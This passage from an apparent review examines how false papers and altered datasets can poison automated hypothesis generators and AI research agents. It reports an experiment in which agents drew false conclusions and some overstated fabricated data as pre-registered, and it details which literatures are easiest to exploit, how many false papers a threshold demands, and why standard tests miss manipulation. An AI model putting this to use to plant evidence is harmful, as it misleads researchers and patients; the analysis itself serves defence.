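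Some agents overstated the credibility of the false data. One wrongly described the altered dataset as pre-registered, meaning that its creators had published their plans before collecting the data. Another wrongly said that the peer-reviewed paper behind the original dataset also cited the altered one. Finding more evidence did not always help, because in some runs the agent found both versions and criticised the genuine one, repeating objections that the researchers had written into the false description.

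The attack produced a false conclusion without caveats in 35.6 percent of runs on the safety of autonomous vehicles and in 68.9 percent of runs on whether using generative AI reduces people's motivation for later tasks. Research on AI and motivation is new, and its findings are disputed. The gap of 33 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 19 to 46) is too large to be due to chance. It appears to be evidence that hypothesis generators are easier to poison on newer subjects with less published research.

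Other differences between the topics make that conclusion unreliable. The two most resistant topics were autonomous vehicles and the effect of immigration on fertility rates. Gyevnár and colleagues note that some prompts for both included instructions to be sceptical. One asked about "disparate reporting requirements" in accident data, and another asked why causes remained contested. The prompts on motivation used theoretical terms the agents may have learned little about, such as "motivational decay".

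Agents also found the altered data more often on some topics than on others, which explains part of the difference. Across all topics, replacing the neutral prompt with the critical one reduced downloads of the altered dataset from 90.7 to 76.7 percent and false conclusions from 61.3 to 26.7 percent. Agents given the critical prompt were less likely to find the altered data or to judge it suitable for the question, but they were not reliably better at recognising false data. An agent that never found the dataset counts as resistant in these figures, whatever it knew about the subject.

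Traffic policing is the clearest exception to the expected pattern. Researchers have studied racial disparities in US traffic stops extensively, but it was not one of the two most resistant topics. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned that disparities exist but had weaker expectations about whether they were growing or shrinking. The altered data concerned this kind of change over time. The genuine Philadelphia dataset ended in 2018, and the team added invented records up to 2024 that showed a trend. They did much the same with a dataset on hiring discrimination that ended in 2021.

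Both attacks put false data where the genuine dataset had none, even though the wider subject was well studied. A large literature may therefore make poisoning harder on the questions it has already answered, but not on related ones. The results for autonomous vehicles complicate this explanation. The researchers filled a gap there too, by inventing mileage figures for the vehicles, yet this topic was the most resistant to poisoning.

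Agents drew false conclusions, with or without caveats, about as often from datasets that contradicted an established finding (60.4 percent) as from datasets that exaggerated one (58.2 percent). If existing knowledge had protected the agents, the contradictory datasets should have fooled them less often. But on hiring, traffic policing and fertility, the genuine data showed little or no change or relationship, so both altered versions contradicted it. Only the other two topics allowed a real comparison between contradiction and exaggeration.

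Gyevnár and colleagues came closest to measuring support by counting the genuine datasets that agents downloaded in each run. Accounting for the share of genuine datasets did not significantly change the differences between topics, so competing datasets don't seem to explain why some topics were more resistant. However, the count leaves out published papers and the agent's training, the kinds of support that matter most to a hypothesis generator.

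All five topics concern social questions on which people disagree. The researchers suggest that agents might have firmer expectations in medicine or the natural sciences, although false data there could also be harder to recognise. Uncaveated success rates also varied by agent, at 62.0 percent for Gemini, 55.3 percent for Claude and 31.3 percent for Codex. All three developers have since released newer models. These rates are for agents with their default instructions. In a second experiment, a structured check of each dataset's origins reduced uncaveated success to zero.

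The agents in this experiment looked for an answer to a given question. Robin and Co-Scientist rank many possible hypotheses, so a planted paper would have to help one of them outrank the others. This ranking might filter out weak evidence that a single agent would accept. But Robin's tournament partly rewards the quality of the supporting literature, and a model that mistakes an altered dataset for a pre-registered study would score it too highly. Neither *Robin* nor *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports a test with planted papers.

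## Unreliable papers already present in small literatures

Hypothesis generators already read unreliable papers, so researchers can study the effects of such papers without planting false ones. Unreliable papers might make up a larger share of small literatures than of large ones. Or the share might be similar everywhere, with each unreliable paper having more influence where there are few others. Some thinly studied subjects would be exposed in either case, but only in the first would small literatures be less reliable on average.

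### Predatory journals in two working systems

*Predatory Medicine* (Saini and Saxena, 2022) traced papers from suspected predatory journals into two existing systems. A predatory journal charges authors to publish and does little or no peer review. Using a public list of suspected journals, Saini and Saxena found 47,051 papers from those journals in PubMed.

One of the systems, mediKanren, reasons over knowledge graphs to suggest drugs for patients with rare or undiagnosed diseases. It draws on SemMedDB, a database of relations extracted from PubMed. The suspect papers supplied 256,641 of the database's 97.8 million relations, or 0.26 percent. These papers were most numerous on subjects with large literatures: 5,510 concerned colorectal cancer, 51 concerned adenoid cystic carcinoma, a rare cancer of the glands, and one concerned Dravet syndrome, a rare childhood epilepsy. The low counts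 for rare diseases don't show that they are safe, because one bad paper out of five matters more than 5,000 out of a few hundred thousand. Saini and Saxena did not work out what share of each disease's literature the suspect papers made up.

They did count shares for the other system, CancerMine, which extracts statements about the genes that drive or suppress each type of cancer. Of its 35,623 papers, 1,637 (4.6 percent) came from suspected predatory journals. The table shows six of the ten claims they examined. The "expected" column gives the number of predatory papers each claim would have if they made up 4.6 percent of its evidence.

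| Gene and cancer | Papers | Expected predatory | Actual predatory | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS, colorectal cancer | 167 | 7.7 | 9 | 5% |
| MYCN, neuroblastoma | 164 | 7.5 | 33 | 20% |
| BRCA1, ovarian cancer | 123 | 5.7 | 4 | 3% |
| TFF1, stomach cancer | 16 | 0.7 | 4 | 25% |
| CDK4, glioblastoma | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 20% |
| ALK, small-cell lung cancer | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 100% |

Every claim on the list has at least one predatory paper, so a claim with five papers could not have appeared there with a share below 20 percent. The high shares in the last three rows therefore do not by themselves show that predatory papers cluster around certain claims. If predatory papers were spread evenly, chance would still leave 4.6 percent of one-paper claims resting entirely on a predatory journal, along with 0.2 percent of two-paper claims and practically no claims with 167 papers. Most thin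 claims would have no predatory papers. In CancerMine, 305 of the 455 cancer types had none.

MYCN had more than four times the expected number of predatory papers, which is harder to attribute to chance. Yet its link to neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of nerve tissue, is one of the best supported on the list. Predatory papers can evidently accumulate on a well-studied link too, perhaps because one journal listed as predatory publishes a lot about the subject.

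The results for mediKanren's output are weaker. For most of 25 concepts, Saini and Saxena gave one version of the software a sample of 200 relations, half of them from predatory journals. In 11 of the 25 example queries they report, the only paper returned was from a predatory journal. Because of how the samples were composed, this doesn't show how often a real user would see such a paper. Saini and Saxena also found predatory papers when they searched the full graphs with a second version, but they don't report how often.

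The study shows that papers with little or no peer review reach the output of such systems, and that neither system had a filter to stop them. It doesn't show how many of the resulting claims are false, because a predatory journal can publish a sound experiment and researchers disagree about which journals are predatory.

### Why a little-known gene suits mass production

Paper mills are a more direct source of false findings. These businesses sell research manuscripts, or places on their author lists, to people who need publications. *BuyTheBy* (2026) is a dataset of 18,710 paper mill advertisements, with 51,812 dated prices.

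Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when five papers on TPD52L2, a gene she had identified, appeared in less than a year. The gene had been the subject of about one paper a year since 1998. Each of the five reported the effects of silencing the gene in a different cancer: breast, stomach, brain, liver or mouth. The papers presented very similar figures in the same order. At least one used the same strand of RNA both to silence the gene and as the control that should have left it alone, yet reported opposite results. Journals have since retracted four of the five, as well as a sixth on lung cancer.

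Byrne, Grima and colleagues (2019), in *The Possibility of Systematic Research Fraud Targeting Under-Studied Human Genes*, explain why an obscure gene would suit a paper mill. Almost any experiment on it is new, so novelty is enough to justify the manuscript. Few people know the gene well enough to review the work, and few earlier findings contradict it. The mill can also reuse its material by keeping the gene and changing the cancer, which Byrne and her colleagues call a "theme and variations" model. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, most of them little studied, so mills have many to choose from.

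Single-gene experiments are also easy to fake. Byrne, Park and colleagues (2022) point out in *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* that these experiments produce small datasets that anyone could invent with basic software, while faking a study of the whole genome may take as much effort as doing one. They found 204 cancer papers that journals had retracted because of the involvement of a paper mill or other undisclosed third party, and 167 of those named a human gene in the title.

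The TPD52L2 papers would have given a knowledge graph links from one obscure gene to five cancers. Link prediction might then have proposed a sixth, because the gene would resemble others with links to many cancers. The papers also had no obvious authors in common, so they would have looked like independent confirmation. Retraction Watch's *Sequence errors are ‘canaries in a coal mine’ in genetics studies* (2025) describes a larger group of 20 papers on one gene that all list the same incorrect primer, a short piece of DNA used to detect a particular sequence.

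### Familiar genes in new pairings

Byrne's group tested the idea on a larger scale and found evidence against it. In *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, Park, West and colleagues (2022) used software to check whether the DNA and RNA sequences listed in more than 11,700 papers matched the genes they were supposed to target. They then checked the flagged papers by hand and found 712 with at least one wrong sequence. Some of these errors are surely honest, but many would have made the reported results impossible.

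The protein-coding genes that these papers focused on had a median of 167 publications, compared with 31 for a randomly chosen human gene. Park and colleagues had expected the problem papers to focus on obscure genes, but concluded that they rarely did. They suggest this is because editors and readers are more interested in genes already known to be important.

That comparison has a weakness, because genuine papers also concentrate on famous genes. Suppose one gene has 1,000 papers and nine others have ten each. A typical gene in this group has ten papers, but 92 percent of the papers are about the famous one. Problem papers would show the same pattern even if they made up the same share of every gene's literature. The finding does show that most problem papers are not about obscure genes, but it doesn't show whether they make up a larger share of an obscure gene's literature, which matters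 more for a hypothesis generator.

Another part of the same study suggests that these papers do cluster on links that few papers have studied. Park and colleagues collected 174 papers on experiments that silenced one of 17 genes in cancer cells, and found wrong sequences in 75 of them. The median gene had eight papers covering eight types of cancer, or roughly one paper for each pairing of a gene and a cancer. ICT1, for example, had one paper each on brain, breast, stomach, lung and prostate cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma. A mill following the theme-and-variations model would produce this pattern with a famous gene as easily as with an obscure one, since it needs only a pairing that nobody has published.

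The collection has two limitations. The team chose most of the genes because they had already appeared in suspicious papers, and it searched only for gene-silencing experiments, so other kinds of evidence may exist for the same pairs. Still, most hypothesis generators look for new pairings of two known concepts, and a false paper on such a pair may be the only one. A novelty filter would drop the pair itself, but not a hypothesis that uses the false link as an intermediate step, such as one about a drug that acts on the gene.

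### Retraction rates in small literatures

*The landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (Lou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the share of problematic papers on little-studied and well-studied molecules. Non-coding RNAs are molecules that cells copy from DNA but do not use to make proteins. Journals have retracted 1.92 percent of the roughly 154,000 papers on them, many times the average for science as a whole.

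Lou and colleagues report that, for non-coding RNAs with at most ten publications each, journals retracted 20.2 percent of papers on microRNAs, a short type (47 of 233), and 21.3 percent of papers on long non-coding RNAs (132 of 619). Among all papers that named a particular molecule, the rates were only 3.3 percent for microRNAs and 4.0 percent for long non-coding RNAs.

These figures would be strong evidence that unreliable papers gather in small literatures, but the totals of 233 and 619 papers look too small. In Lou and colleagues' parallel count of papers criticised on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, microRNAs with *fewer* than ten publications accounted for 587 papers. Including those with exactly ten should not reduce the number. The most likely explanation is that each count included only molecules with at least one retracted or criticised paper. A microRNA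 whose only paper was retracted would then count as 100 percent retracted, while one whose only paper was sound would be left out.

Using the larger totals from the PubPeer count lowers the retraction rates to 8.0 percent for microRNAs and 8.7 percent for long non-coding RNAs. If those totals also leave molecules out, the true rates are lower still and may be no higher than average. Such omissions hardly affect molecules with hundreds of papers, since nearly all of them will have had a retraction. Among these, miR-195, with 574 papers, had a rate of 5.7 percent, while the most heavily studied, such as miR-146 and miR-34, were below 1.92 percent. This fits the claim about thin evidence, but these are only a few examples, and 574 papers is not a thin literature.

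Lou and colleagues also mapped the papers so that abstracts with similar wording sat close together. One small area held 452 papers, 416 of which had osteosarcoma, a rare bone cancer, in the title. Three-quarters of the 452 titles followed one of a few formats. Image-checking software flagged possible duplicated pictures in 124 of the 325 papers from this area that had not yet been retracted or criticised. The cluster looks like mass production aimed at one disease, though similar wording does not prove fraud.

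Studies of whole research topics are less informative about thin evidence, because even their smallest categories are large. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found that human–computer interaction had 76 times the average retraction rate across science. That field makes up only 0.06 percent of publications, but this is still about 25,000 papers. High retraction rates often coincided with rapid growth, so new subjects may be at risk while their genuine literature is still small, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this separately.

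Retraction rates also depend on somebody noticing a problem. Papers about an obscure molecule have few expert readers, so bad ones may go unretracted for longer than bad papers about a famous molecule. Retraction rates would then understate the share of unreliable papers in small literatures.

### Growing volume and slow correction

Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, screened 2.6 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024 rather than relying on retractions alone. They used a language model trained on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. It flagged 261,245 of the cancer papers, or 9.87 percent. The model classified 91 percent of papers correctly in validation, but a flag means only that a paper resembles known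 paper-mill work.

Bone, stomach and liver cancer were overrepresented among flagged papers. Bone cancer is rare, and its overrepresentation fits the osteosarcoma cluster. But stomach and liver cancer are common worldwide and have large literatures, so rarity alone doesn't explain the pattern.

Language models have added another kind of unreliable material, invented references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and counted how many more had untraceable titles than before such models came into use. They estimate that 146,932 invented references were added in 2025 across three preprint collections and one archive of journal articles. Moderators at the preprint server arXiv let through 78.8 percent of those submitted there. In biology preprints that were later published in journals, 85.3 percent of the invented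 references remained.

An invented reference adds no finding to a knowledge graph. It could have more effect on a language model that ranks hypotheses partly by the quality of the supporting literature, as Robin's does, because a claim with many citations looks well supported. Zhao and colleagues break their results down by field but not by how much research a subject has, so their results don't show whether invented references are more common in small literatures.

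Journals correct papers much more slowly than they publish them. Of the 712 papers with wrong sequences, 693 had still not been corrected when Park and colleagues published their results. Park and colleagues also checked five gene databases that software compiles from published papers. Each already contained between one and 207 of the papers with wrong sequences, and the databases covering microRNAs contained the most. Of the 9,108 non-coding RNA papers that drew criticism on PubPeer, journals had retracted 2,617. Lou and colleagues read the comments on 100 of the others. For 95 of them, the comments raised serious concerns, such as manipulated images or invented data.

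Software may keep using a paper's findings after the paper is retracted. Saini and Saxena searched SemMedDB for the label "Retracted:" and found 398 relations still in the database. According to Madhavapeddy's *Is AI poisoning the scientific literature?* (2025), most systematic reviews that cite retracted papers remain uncorrected a year after their authors learn of the problem. In a large literature, later work may outweigh the false result in the meantime, but a rare disease may get no new papers that year.

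Limiting how many papers each person can post would protect well-studied questions from poisoning better than questions on which nobody has published. If a preprint server allowed each account two papers a month, a single account would need more than eight years to outnumber 200 genuine papers, although a paper mill could spread the work among its many customers. But a single false paper would be within the limit, and one false abstract was enough to promote most of the drugs in the Scorpius experiment.

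## Why the usual tests of hypothesis generators miss manipulation

Slow correction would matter less if developers could tell when a false paper had changed their software's proposals, but their usual tests are not designed to show this. In *Evaluation of Literature-Based Discovery Systems* (2008), Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt describe four ways to evaluate a system. Developers can check whether it repeats Swanson's discoveries, compare its proposals with later papers, ask experts about them, or publish them in medical journals. A few teams have also tested proposals in the laboratory. None of these methods compares a system's proposals with those it would have made without some of its papers.

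In the closest measurement, Alber and colleagues' poisoned language models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, although they produced more harmful text. The claim that the usual tests of hypothesis generators miss manipulation is an inference from how each test works.

### Repeating Swanson's discoveries

The most common test gives the software only the papers published before one of Swanson's discoveries and checks how high it ranks his answer. Swanson described his reasoning in detail, which makes the test easy to set up and lets developers also check whether the software finds his B terms. The most extensive test of this kind that Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt found was of Manjal, which reproduced five of his discoveries.

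The known answer is one item on a long list. When Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt's system, LitLinker, reproduced the link between migraine and magnesium, it proposed 545 terms. Finding magnesium among them shows nothing about the other 544. Developers also know the answer in advance and can adjust the system's settings until it appears.

Even a perfect record on five cases would be weak evidence, because a system that finds only 55 percent of such discoveries would still find all five about one time in 20. Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, accepts that this method was reasonable when the field was young but compares relying on it now to drawing conclusions from a clinical study of a few patients. *LION LBD* describes an attempt to build a larger set, starting with 50 candidate discoveries from cancer research published between 2006 and 2016.

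The answers are also less certain than their use as a benchmark implies. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) is the full report of the trial Swanson cited. The researchers gave 32 patients capsules of fish oil or olive oil and timed how long an attack took to stop the blood flow in a finger. After six weeks, the median time in the fish oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes.

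The researchers found a benefit only in primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease, and not in secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies diseases such as scleroderma. They could no longer trigger an attack in five of 11 patients with primary Raynaud's taking fish oil, compared with one of nine taking olive oil. The passage Swanson quoted, from an earlier summary of the trial in 1988, does not distinguish between the two forms.

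Later evidence did not settle the matter. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) reviewed 20 randomised trials, three of them on essential fatty acids, and found no significant differences for any nutritional supplement. Most of the trials were poor in quality and predated 1990.

Magnesium has done somewhat better. *Dietary Modulation of Migraine* lists two trials from 1996 with different results. In one, with 81 adults, attacks became 41.6 percent less frequent with magnesium and 15.8 percent less frequent with a placebo. In the other, with 69 adults, 28.6 percent of the magnesium group and 29.4 percent of the placebo group improved by at least half. The trials used different magnesium compounds and doses. Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues (2025), in *Magnesium and Migraine*, conclude from the accumulated research that supplements are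 effective, although studies disagree about whether people with migraine have low blood magnesium.

A system therefore passes this test by repeating Swanson's inference, whether or not fish oil helps patients. If fish oil does nothing for Raynaud's, a system that correctly ranked it low would fail.

A test based on the fish oil case uses papers from before 1986, so it excludes a false paper added in 2026 and cannot test the hypothesis planted in that paper. The software could rank fish oil first in the test and still rank a planted drug first for its users.

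Language models also make testing harder. The field's standard example is still the link between fish oil and Raynaud's, and *SKiM-GPT*, which describes a system that combines literature-based discovery with a language model, uses it to introduce the subject. A model trained on recent text has probably learned this link already, even if its search tool returns only old papers.

### Comparing proposals with later papers

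Time slicing tests the software against everything researchers published later, instead of the few known answers. Developers choose a cut-off date, run the software on papers published before it, and count how many of the proposed links appear in later papers. In an early version, Hristovski and colleagues used papers on multiple sclerosis from 1990 to 1995 and looked for the proposed links in papers from 1996 to 1999.

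Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt applied the method more widely. They ran LitLinker on papers from before 2004 for ten randomly chosen diseases. For each disease, the answer key contained every drug, chemical, gene or molecular sequence that appeared with it in a paper from the next 31 months but in none of the earlier papers. They then calculated two scores:

precision = proposals in the answer key / all proposals

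recall = proposals in the answer key / everything in the answer key

Suppose a system proposes 20 drugs for a disease, and 50 drugs first appear with that disease in later papers. If eight of the 20 are among the 50, precision is 40 percent and recall is 16 percent.

Suppose false papers from before the cut-off push a useless drug onto the list in place of one of the 20. The effect on the scores depends on which drug it replaces and whether anyone follows up the planted idea. One later paper is enough to put the useless drug in the answer key, even if that paper reports that the drug does not work.

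| Drug displaced | Later paper on the planted drug? | Hits | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no planted drug) | – | 8 of 20 | 40% | 16% |
| One that was not in the answer key | No | 8 of 20 | 40% | 16% |
| One that was not in the answer key | Yes | 9 of 20 | 45% | 18% |
| One that was in the answer key | No | 7 of 20 | 35% | 14% |
| One that was in the answer key | Yes | 8 of 20 | 40% | 16% |

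Manipulation lowers the scores in only one of the four cases, and it raises them when a laboratory spends time disproving the planted idea. The numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured this effect, but it follows because the answer key counts any later paper that mentions the two concepts together, even one that refutes the link. An attacker could also supply such a paper.

Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt also compare a system's results with random guessing. If k is the number of proposals, n the size of the answer key and m the number of terms the system could have proposed, the probability of getting exactly i hits by chance is

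p = C(n, i) × C(m − n, k − i) / C(m, k)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. If the system in the example chose from 1,000 drugs, random guessing would get one hit on average, and the chance of exactly eight hits would be about one in 600,000. A ninth hit from a planted drug would make the system look even better.

Moreau's main objection is that most of the answer key is noise. Time slicing could count pairs such as *Ebolavirus* and professional burnout, or Alzheimer's disease and "elderly", as discoveries because the terms appear together in Medline. The share of real discoveries is unknown and probably low, so the score measures how well a system predicts which terms will appear together.

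The answer key also leaves out true ideas that nobody has pursued yet. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt acknowledge that precision is a lower bound, because a proposal counted as wrong today may turn out to be right. *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery* likewise notes that the method cannot tell whether a proposal is wrong or simply new. A planted drug that never appears in a later paper therefore looks the same as a good idea that researchers ignored.

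Later papers also concentrate on already popular subjects, which adds to the advantage that link-prediction tests give concepts with many links. The scores are least informative about rare diseases. If only two new drugs appear with a disease after the cut-off, recall must be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and it would vary widely even without manipulation. Averaging over many diseases gives a steadier score but hides damage to any one of them. If a planted drug cut precision by five percentage points for one of ten diseases, the average would fall by half a point.

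Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt also point out a limitation that matters more for poisoning, which is that time slicing checks the final proposals but not the intermediate terms that led to them. If a false link between a disease and a protein raises a drug's rank, the test checks only the drug. The proposal could even turn out correct for unrelated reasons, and the false link would stay in the graph.

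The method still has practical advantages, since it is automatic, works for any number of diseases, and allows direct comparisons between systems. Moreau considers it unfit for purpose in the long run but wants journals to require it for now, because the usual alternative is testing on a handful of Swanson's cases.

The hidden-link test that Bonner and colleagues used needs no dates, but it treats every link in the graph as true. If a false paper had created one of the hidden links, the test would credit the software for predicting it.

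Some newer benchmarks also assess how important a later connection turned out to be, so trivial joint mentions count for less. This addresses part of Moreau's objection, but it could help a planted idea if the importance measure depends on how much attention the idea later received.

### What counts as a discovery

Time slicing also assumes that a link is new if the software's representation of the earlier papers doesn't contain it. Ronald Kostoff, a text-mining researcher, challenged this in a 2007 letter about three discoveries that Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt had reported, one each for Alzheimer's disease, migraine and schizophrenia. For Alzheimer's disease and migraine he found several earlier publications that made the same connection, and for schizophrenia he found an earlier patent. He made the wider argument in *Where is the Discovery in Literature-Based Discovery?* (2008).

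Kostoff attributes many such mistakes to the use of MeSH, the set of about 22,500 subject terms that indexers assign to papers in Medline. Indexers sometimes leave out a relevant term, so the software finds no paper tagged with both subjects, even though a paper's text may discuss both.

His most detailed example concerns curcumin, a compound in the spice turmeric. Srinivasan and a colleague had used Manjal, with data from November 2003, to propose it for retinal disease, Crohn's disease and multiple sclerosis. Kostoff found a 2002 paper that linked curcumin to multiple sclerosis, and five other papers had cited it by the middle of 2003. Two publications from 2002 covered inflammatory bowel disease, and commercial eye drops containing curcumin had existed since at least the 1990s. More than 2,300 papers in Medline were about curcumin or closely related terms, and over a fifth of those dealt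 with its effect on inflammation. Kostoff thought it unlikely that so many researchers would have overlooked a major inflammatory disease.

He applied the same standard to fish oil. Researchers had written about its effects on vascular disease since the late 1970s, and medical references often class Raynaud's as a peripheral vascular disease. So whether Swanson made a discovery depends on how broadly one defines the Raynaud's literature. Kostoff suggests that Swanson's work on fish oil may have been an "innovation", his term for drawing attention to a known link that nobody was exploiting fast enough. Similarly, *The promise of connected science* quotes the writer Michael Nielsen, who says that a few papers had tentatively connected magnesium deficiency with migraine before Swanson did.

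A missing link may also mean that experts considered an idea and dismissed it. One system found that Huntington's disease and diabetes both involve reduced insulin, and its developers suggested insulin as a treatment for Huntington's. A specialist told Kostoff that the problem in Huntington's lies in the release of insulin, so there was no reason to expect insulin to treat the disease. A poisoner could exploit pairs like this, because if the experts never published their reasons for rejecting an idea, the software has nothing to weigh against a false paper that supports it.

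Moreau accepts that the three discoveries Kostoff criticised were not discoveries. But the original researchers had studied the cases in detail and the journal's reviewers had presumably checked them, which he takes as a sign that people disagree about what a discovery is. He expects different fields to need separate benchmarks. He also argues that the field has defined its task too narrowly, because developers now consider only the ABC model, although Swanson described three types of discovery and a later researcher added two more.

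Neil Smalheiser, who worked with Swanson on several of the original discoveries, has also called for a broader approach. Sebastian and Smalheiser (2023) argue in *Emerging areas in literature-based discovery* that future systems should be able to judge which gaps in the literature are worth bridging. Such systems would handle cases like insulin and Huntington's better than a search for missing links does. But they would have to judge a gap's value from published papers, so a convincing false paper could make a worthless gap look promising.

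Kostoff's remedy is a four-step check. Researchers search the main scientific databases for any paper that already makes the connection, follow citations between the two subjects, search patents, and consult experts on both subjects. The first three steps test only whether an idea is new, so, like a novelty filter, they would miss false evidence about an intermediate link. Someone could also get a genuine hypothesis ruled out at these steps by publishing a worthless paper that mentions it first.

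Only the experts in the last step are likely to question the evidence itself, and they are the hardest people to find for a disease with only ten papers about it.

The disagreement over definitions persists in work on language-model systems. Wu and Rajtmajer found that many developers do not define a hypothesis and instead rely on the definition implied by their test dataset. In some of these datasets, the hypotheses are claims that people extracted from published papers. If one of those papers was planted, its claim could become part of the answer key, and a system that produced the claim would be marked correct.

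### Asking experts

Experts can judge whether a mechanism makes sense, which counting later papers does not measure. In one study that Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt describe, a medical researcher with a background in pharmacology and immunology looked for new uses for thalidomide. The researcher chose promising immunological terms from the software's list and assessed the diseases the software connected to them. For each disease, the software supplied the sentences linking thalidomide to the immunological term and that term to the disease. The work took several one-hour sessions over two weeks and produced four candidates, including chronic hepatitis C and acute pancreatitis.

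This procedure shows the expert the reasoning behind a proposal, so they might notice that a crucial sentence comes from an odd source. But the software selects the sentences the expert sees, and a planted sentence would be among them. An expert who knows the subject well may recognise it as false, but when the subject is an unfamiliar protein or a new drug, that sentence may be the only information they have.

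Srinivasan and Libbus tried a more independent check in their work on turmeric. A medical researcher read the turmeric papers and listed 27 intermediate terms, which they compared with the 26 that Manjal had found. This is one of the few tests that examine intermediate links. It would reveal a planted term if the researcher disbelieved the false paper, but a researcher who trusted the paper would list the same term.

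Experts may also disagree about which ideas are interesting, and their opinions are hard to turn into a score for comparing systems. Smalheiser and colleagues avoided part of this problem in a five-year project with working neuroscientists, who chose their own questions for a system called Arrowsmith, recorded their searches in electronic notebooks and spoke to the developers every week. Following ideas for this long gives researchers more time to discover which are false, but Moreau notes that large collaborative studies take a lot of effort and funding.

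Developers can replace the expert with software that checks how well existing knowledge supports each step of a language model's reasoning. These checks help to separate true hypotheses from the many that language models make up. They are much less suited to detecting poisoning because, like Alber and colleagues' screen, they may themselves rely on planted papers.

### Laboratory tests

An experiment can show that a proposed drug does not work, however many papers report that it does. It is the only one of these methods whose result does not depend on publications or on people who have read them, but experiments can test very few proposals.

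Wren and colleagues used their software to look for treatments for cardiac hypertrophy, an enlargement of the heart muscle. It found 19,718 candidate terms, and the team tested the one ranked third, the antipsychotic drug chlorpromazine. They gave two groups of mice a drug that enlarges the heart and gave one group chlorpromazine as well. The mice that received both drugs had significantly less enlargement.

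Kostoff doubted that this was a useful discovery. Chlorpromazine can disturb the heart's rhythm, and related drugs have a long record of doing so. He argued that the software ranked the drug highly because papers often mentioned it together with heart problems, whether it caused or relieved them. Two specialists told him that the evidence did not justify pursuing the drug for patients. The mouse result may still be correct, since a drug can reduce heart enlargement and harm the heart in other ways. But the successful experiment did not show that the software had ranked the drug highly for a good reason.

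A failed experiment is equally uninformative about the ranking, because honest proposals often fail too, as two of three leukaemia drugs from Co-Scientist did. If each honest proposal has a one-in-five chance of working and a team tests five, the chance that all five fail is 33 percent. Replacing one of them with a planted drug that cannot work raises that chance only to 41 percent. A single round of failures would therefore give the team no reason to suspect manipulation.

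Nor does a failure always defeat the attacker's purpose, which may only have been to get the drug tested or to advertise the prediction.

### A test that would settle the main claim

Researchers could test whether thin evidence makes poisoning easier by planting false papers about pairs with different amounts of support. The pairs would have to be otherwise alike. The Scorpius comparison of rare and common drugs was a start. A fuller experiment could use a private copy of the literature and proceed as follows.

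1. **Choose pairs at several levels of support.** The diseases might have about 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 genuine papers, with equally well-studied drugs at every level. A separate set of pairs would keep the support for both concepts the same and vary only the number of papers on an intermediate link.
2. **Match the starting positions.** Every drug should begin at about the same rank for its disease, such as between 900th and 1,100th. The score it needs to reach the top ten should also be similar, or the researchers should adjust for the difference.
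3. **Add matched false links.** The planted abstracts should have the same length, style and type of claim, and should connect the drug to concepts with similar numbers of links. Otherwise a well-placed hub could look like an effect of thin evidence.
4. **Control what the system reads.** For a language model that searches for papers, the planted abstract should appear in the same position among the same number of documents each time. A second run with the normal search would then show how much more often false papers reach the model on small subjects.
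5. **Compare with a harmless addition.** The researchers should repeat each run with an equally long abstract that has no bearing on the pair. Retraining can change ranks by itself, and embeddings with little data may change more.

The effect at each level is the share of drugs that reach the top ten with the false abstract, minus the share that do with the harmless one. Suppose each level has 200 pairs. For diseases with ten papers, 60 drugs reach the top ten with the false abstract and four with the harmless one, a difference of 28 percentage points. For diseases with 1,000 papers, the counts are 20 and four, a difference of 8 points. The effect would then be 20 points larger for the thinly studied diseases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 28 points if the four groups were independent.

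If the effect of manipulation declines steadily as the number of papers on the disease rises, that would support the claim that manipulation is easier where evidence is thin. If the effect stays the same however many papers there are, the claim would be wrong for that system. If it declines only as papers on the intermediate link increase, a large literature on each concept would offer little protection to a new combination of them. The result may well differ between systems that count joint mentions, systems that learn embeddings, and language models, so each type would need its own test.

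The same researchers could test the other half of the claim, about where new hypotheses come from, by running each system on the clean collection and counting the papers its leading proposals are based on.

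## Requiring a minimum of evidence

Until somebody runs that experiment, developers can refuse to rely on thin evidence by setting an evidence threshold, a rule that excludes a link until enough papers, or enough independent sources, support it. But most published links have very little support, so even a low threshold discards a large share of what researchers have found.

### Counting papers

The simplest threshold is a minimum number of papers, m. If n genuine papers support a link and n is less than m, an attacker needs m − n false ones to get the link accepted.

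| Genuine papers on the link | False papers needed if m = 2 | If m = 3 | If m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A zero means that the rule already accepts the link.

The rule helps most with links that nobody has reported. In the Scorpius experiment, requiring at least two abstracts per link would have kept the planted links out until a second false abstract appeared. Attackers can easily generate abstracts with a language model, so their extra work is mainly in getting more of them published.

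A minimum of m papers gives much less protection to links that already have m − 1 genuine papers, because an attacker can choose one of these as the intermediate link and supply the last paper. *Extraction of relations between genes and diseases from text* (Bravo, Piñero and colleagues, 2015) describes text-mining software that extracted 530,347 links between genes and diseases from 737,712 abstracts. Of these links, 363,382 (68.5 percent) came from a single paper, so one false paper would be enough to get any of them accepted under a minimum of two. Raising the minimum to three would leave only the 72,693 links (13.7 percent) that came from two papers within reach of a single false paper.

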